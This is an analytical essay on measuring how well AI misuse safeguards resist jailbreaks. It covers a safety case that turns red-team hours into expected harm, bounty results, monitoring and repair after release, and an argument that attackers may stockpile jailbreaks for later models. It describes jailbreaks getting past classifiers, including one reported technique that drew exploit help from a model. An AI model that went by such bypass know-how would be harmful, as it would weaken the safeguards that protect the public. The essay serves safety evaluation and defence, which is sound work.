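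AI also makes it harder to state a bound in hours. If the hazard rate is constant, the first bounty's results imply that participants with the skills and tools of 2024 would need an average of at least 1,080 hours to succeed. If a later AI model let each of them do ten hours' work in one, the bound would fall to 108 hours with no change to the classifier.

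## What developers may claim from a trial

Even if a trial shows that attackers need an average of at least 1,080 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the developer's decision to release the model still depends on who might want the harmful answers, how long they would keep trying and how much damage they could do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this decision for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one starts from a lower bound on attackers' effort and ends with an upper bound on the average harm they would cause.

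### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a threshold, *T*. The attackers are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues do not set a value for *T* because they intend their argument to apply to different threats and measures of harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

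The argument has five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of work.
3. The developer adds the time that real attackers would lose to account bans, then extends the curves beyond the end of the trial.
4. A model converts the delay into a lower chance that an attempt succeeds.
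5. The developer multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success, subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and compares the result with *T*.

Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

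*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards affect only *p*(*t*). If a novice with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Getting the same *r* answers past the safeguards takes an extra time *E*(*r*), so

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*),

where *g* and *u* are the chances of success with the guarded and unguarded assistant. The attacker gets equally far, but later. (The paper's formula for the risk without any assistant contains *u*, which must be a misprint, since every guarded assistant would then appear to reduce risk.)

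Suppose, for example, that an attacker needs 60 answers from an assistant, can get three a day, and has a 5% chance of success after getting them all. There are ten attempts a year. Without safeguards, collecting the answers takes 20 days, and half of the attackers would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.25 a year. If safeguards add 40 days and one attacker in ten would persist for 60 days, the expected number falls to 10 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05. But if one in five would persist that long, it is 0.10, even though the red team's findings are the same.

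The model therefore depends heavily on inputs that no red team can supply.

| Input | Measured or judged |
|---|---|
| Time to get answers past the safeguards, *E*(*r*) | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured by a second red team; experts adjust for illegal methods |
| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Judged by experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
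| Useful requests per day, *Q* | Judged by experts, using the same tests; at most three in the example |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Judged |
| Number of attempts, *a* | Judged |
| Time attackers will invest, *f*(*t*) | Judged; over two weeks by definition |
| Damage per success, *D* | Judged |
| Threshold, *T* | Chosen by the developer |

Expert assessment is also the only evidence that Clymer and colleagues list for several of the supporting claims, including that the set of requests is representative and that the model's assumptions are cautious. They acknowledge that some of those assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them err on the safe side. They call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but consider it better than no model.

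Even the measured input can be mostly an assumption. Nobody in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the 1,080 hours come from assuming a constant hazard rate. Without that assumption, the developer could claim a delay of only about 18 hours, the average time each participant spent, which would hardly deter someone prepared to spend more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues propose that red teamers keep searching for months while the model is in use, so that the developer has to extrapolate less.

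### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The safety case allows for the safeguards failing. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the expected harm took three months to rise above the threshold *T*, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects. The hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk rise, so it has about two months to notice the rise.

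One month is an arbitrary figure, as Clymer and colleagues say. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt or when they start. That seems optimistic for a widely publicized jailbreak, and a surge of new attempts would shorten the three months.

### The safeguard-evaluation principles

The safety case builds on five steps that the AI Security Institute published in February 2025 as principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. A developer should:

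1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the other safeguards effective.
3. Document evidence that they work, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan to test the safeguards again regularly, since new jailbreaks may appear.
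5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in step 1.

These steps would expose many of the gaps between a trial and a deployment. A developer that followed them would have to say which attackers any reported success rate applies to. But the steps set no pass mark, so two developers could follow all five and accept very different levels of risk. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) presents the safety case as one way to choose a measure and a threshold, "though not the only pathway".

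### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their conclusions

Neither company's public conclusions include a figure for expected harm, which is the final step of the safety case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, while Anthropic's announcements mostly report counts from trials and state an aim. The table gives the key words of six statements.

| Statement | What it amounts to |
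|---|---|
| Anthropic on its production-grade classifiers: "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" | A count of zero, with no bound |
| Anthropic on Fable 5: the aim is to make jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" to detect and stop before wide use | A lower bound on attackers' effort, as a goal and without a figure |
| Anthropic on the technique that Amazon reported: "blocked in over 99% of cases" | An average miss rate below 1%, for one technique |
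| Anthropic on Mythos 5.1's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons: a judgement held "with some uncertainty" | A judgement about the model's capability, with no claim about misses |
| OpenAI on Astra: "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" | A comparison, with no bound for either model |
| OpenAI on Astra: safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, without a figure |

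The last statement is the closest to the safety case's main claim, because it concerns harm in deployment, but it is also the hardest to check. OpenAI made it under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities need stronger protection. It had first delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. The delay suggests that the standard affected OpenAI's decisions, but an outsider can't tell from the statement what result would have stopped the release.

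Developers could include a bound in some of these claims. If the attempts on the production-grade system were independent, the 95% upper bound on its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities would be 0.024 per thousand, almost five times the 0.005 that Anthropic published. For Fable 5, participants in the public bounty worked more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Finding one would therefore take at least 330 hours on average, assuming a constant hazard rate and ignoring that participants attacked an older model. Both figures apply to people like the participants, working under the bounty's rules.

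Anthropic doesn't claim to have bounded the worst case. When it returned Fable 5 to service, it wrote that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible" and that it expected people to find more jailbreaks. This is consistent with aiming to make jailbreaks slow and costly, so a new one doesn't by itself prove the company wrong. But nobody can test a claim about cost unless it includes a figure. Without one, if an expert found a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, we couldn't tell whether "very costly and high-effort" was still true.

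Anthropic's wider policy now goes further. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) has committed to publishing Risk Reports that quantify risk across its deployed models. Version 3.2 also lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, request outside review of the reports. This could be especially useful for the judged inputs, where a developer has an interest in the answer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic thought the previous version had created a bad incentive of this kind. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

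### What evidence after release can add

Once people are using the model, a developer can replace some of the assumptions with observations. Continuing bounties extend the search and open it to more people. After returning Fable 5 to service, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks. In 2025 it had also begun accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites, provided they concerned biological threats. Accepting such reports helps with a weakness of closed trials, in which each participant has to find a method personally. Clymer and colleagues would go further by giving red teamers a budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might.

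Monitoring covers people who never enter a bounty. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Its safeguards plan for an earlier generation of models combines live classifiers with "more powerful offline classifiers" that check for jailbreaks afterwards. The offline classifiers can take longer on each conversation because no user is waiting.

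Account bans make searching for a jailbreak risky for an attacker. In the safety case, red teamers keep their accounts during the main trial, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the lost time to their score. OpenAI took a milder measure with Astra, training it to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. These measures depend on noticing failed attempts, and an attacker who already has a working jailbreak may make very few.

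Fast repair limits how long a jailbreak remains useful. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. In one day, a red teamer with a working jailbreak could get every answer on the list, while a novice would benefit from only about three, so the developer also retrains after every three successes during the trial. To test repairs more thoroughly, it can make several variations on a successful jailbreak, give them to different red teamers and see how many still work after the repair.

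Anthropic, for example, trained a classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5 within 18 days of suspending access to the model. The repair took much longer than 24 hours but met the safety case's one-month limit, and Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and other partners. Nobody could use the technique on Fable 5 while the model was offline. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

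Changing a classifier after release can also weaken the evidence from its trial. In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, which then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous content, but did not give a miss rate in its announcement. Any bound from a trial of the broader classifier does not apply to the new one.

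### Misses that nobody notices

In an APAC trial, the red team told the organisers what it had hidden. After an AI system's release, the developer learns of a miss only through monitoring or a report. Suppose monitoring detects each successful jailbreak with probability *s*, and detects none in a year. If successful jailbreaks occur independently, the 95% upper bound on their expected number per year is about 3/*s*, which is 3 if monitoring detects all of them and 30 if it detects one in ten.

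A developer could estimate *s* by having testers use working jailbreaks on the live service without warning the people who monitor it. But the estimate would be too high if real attackers hide better than the testers. The offline classifiers may also share weaknesses with the live ones, in which case a jailbreak that gets past the offline classifiers is more likely than average to get past the live ones.

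Attackers may also be waiting. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and fix it, so someone with a good one may save it for a more capable model. In the essay's simple model, a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, and its value, if it still works, grows by its original amount every *τ* months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

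0.5^(Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*),

which is highest when Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at zero if that is negative. The essay takes *τ* to be 4.3 months, the time in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles, according to the evaluation organisation METR. An attacker should then wait if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months and almost doubles the expected value.

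The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is saving jailbreaks for later use, and the growth in value it assumes is a guess. But if the essay is even partly right, a quiet year is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong. The safety case's plan to respond as the risk rises would also be weaker, because several attackers might start using saved jailbreaks when a new model comes out.

### Whether a cost to attackers is enough

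Clymer et al. and Anthropic argue that a developer can release a model despite jailbreaks if jailbreaking it takes enough time and money. Most people who might misuse a model have limited amounts of both, so a delay makes some of them give up and gives the developer a chance to catch others. The developer does not need to bound the worst case, because the decision to release depends on expected harm.

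For rare, catastrophic misuse, Uesato and colleagues' warning that a low average error can hide a catastrophic failure is a strong counterargument. Herley's objection also applies, since the attack that matters may be one the red team never considered. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version, but people got past its restrictions within days.

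Anthropic replies to this last kind of criticism that jailbreaks differ in severity. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Its draft severity scale gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, however easily it works. For other jailbreaks, the rating also depends on how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how hard they are to find.

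This seems a fair answer about that technique, and the safety case makes the same kind of comparison when it subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. But if every developer compares its model with what is already available, each release can add little risk while the total keeps rising. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found mixed results when it compared major models' safeguards, so a developer may well be able to point to a weaker rival.

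The argument about catastrophes is harder to answer, but the safety case partly answers it. Suppose a developer will accept an average of one catastrophe in 1,000 years and expects ten attempts a year. Each attempt may then have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a success. But if experts judge that only one attempt in 100 would succeed even with an unguarded assistant, the safeguards need to stop only 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and 299 independent trials without a failure could support that. Most of the safety would then come from the difficulty of the rest of the project.

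That means the trial needs to show less, but the claim depends more on the experts' judgement. If one attempt in ten would succeed with an unguarded assistant, the safeguards must stop 99.9% of attempts, and showing that they do requires 2,995 trials. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the safeguards may stop almost nobody until the developer repairs them.

The delay also has to be long compared with the attacker's project. The AI Security Institute's experts needed seven hours to jailbreak the better protected of the two models they compared. For a project that takes two weeks of full-time work, or 80 hours, that would add about 9%. A novice would probably need longer and might get banned while searching for a jailbreak, but could also copy or buy an expert's method. I therefore think a claim based on attackers' effort is credible mainly when the developer can detect and fix a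 jailbreak before attackers finish using it, and much less credible when it relies on the jailbreak being hard to find.

Clymer and colleagues accept that this limits which threats their argument can cover. The argument works best for harm that takes weeks or months of repeated help from the assistant. A repair after a month comes too late if a few answers are enough or if an attacker can cause the harm within days, and they leave such cases open.
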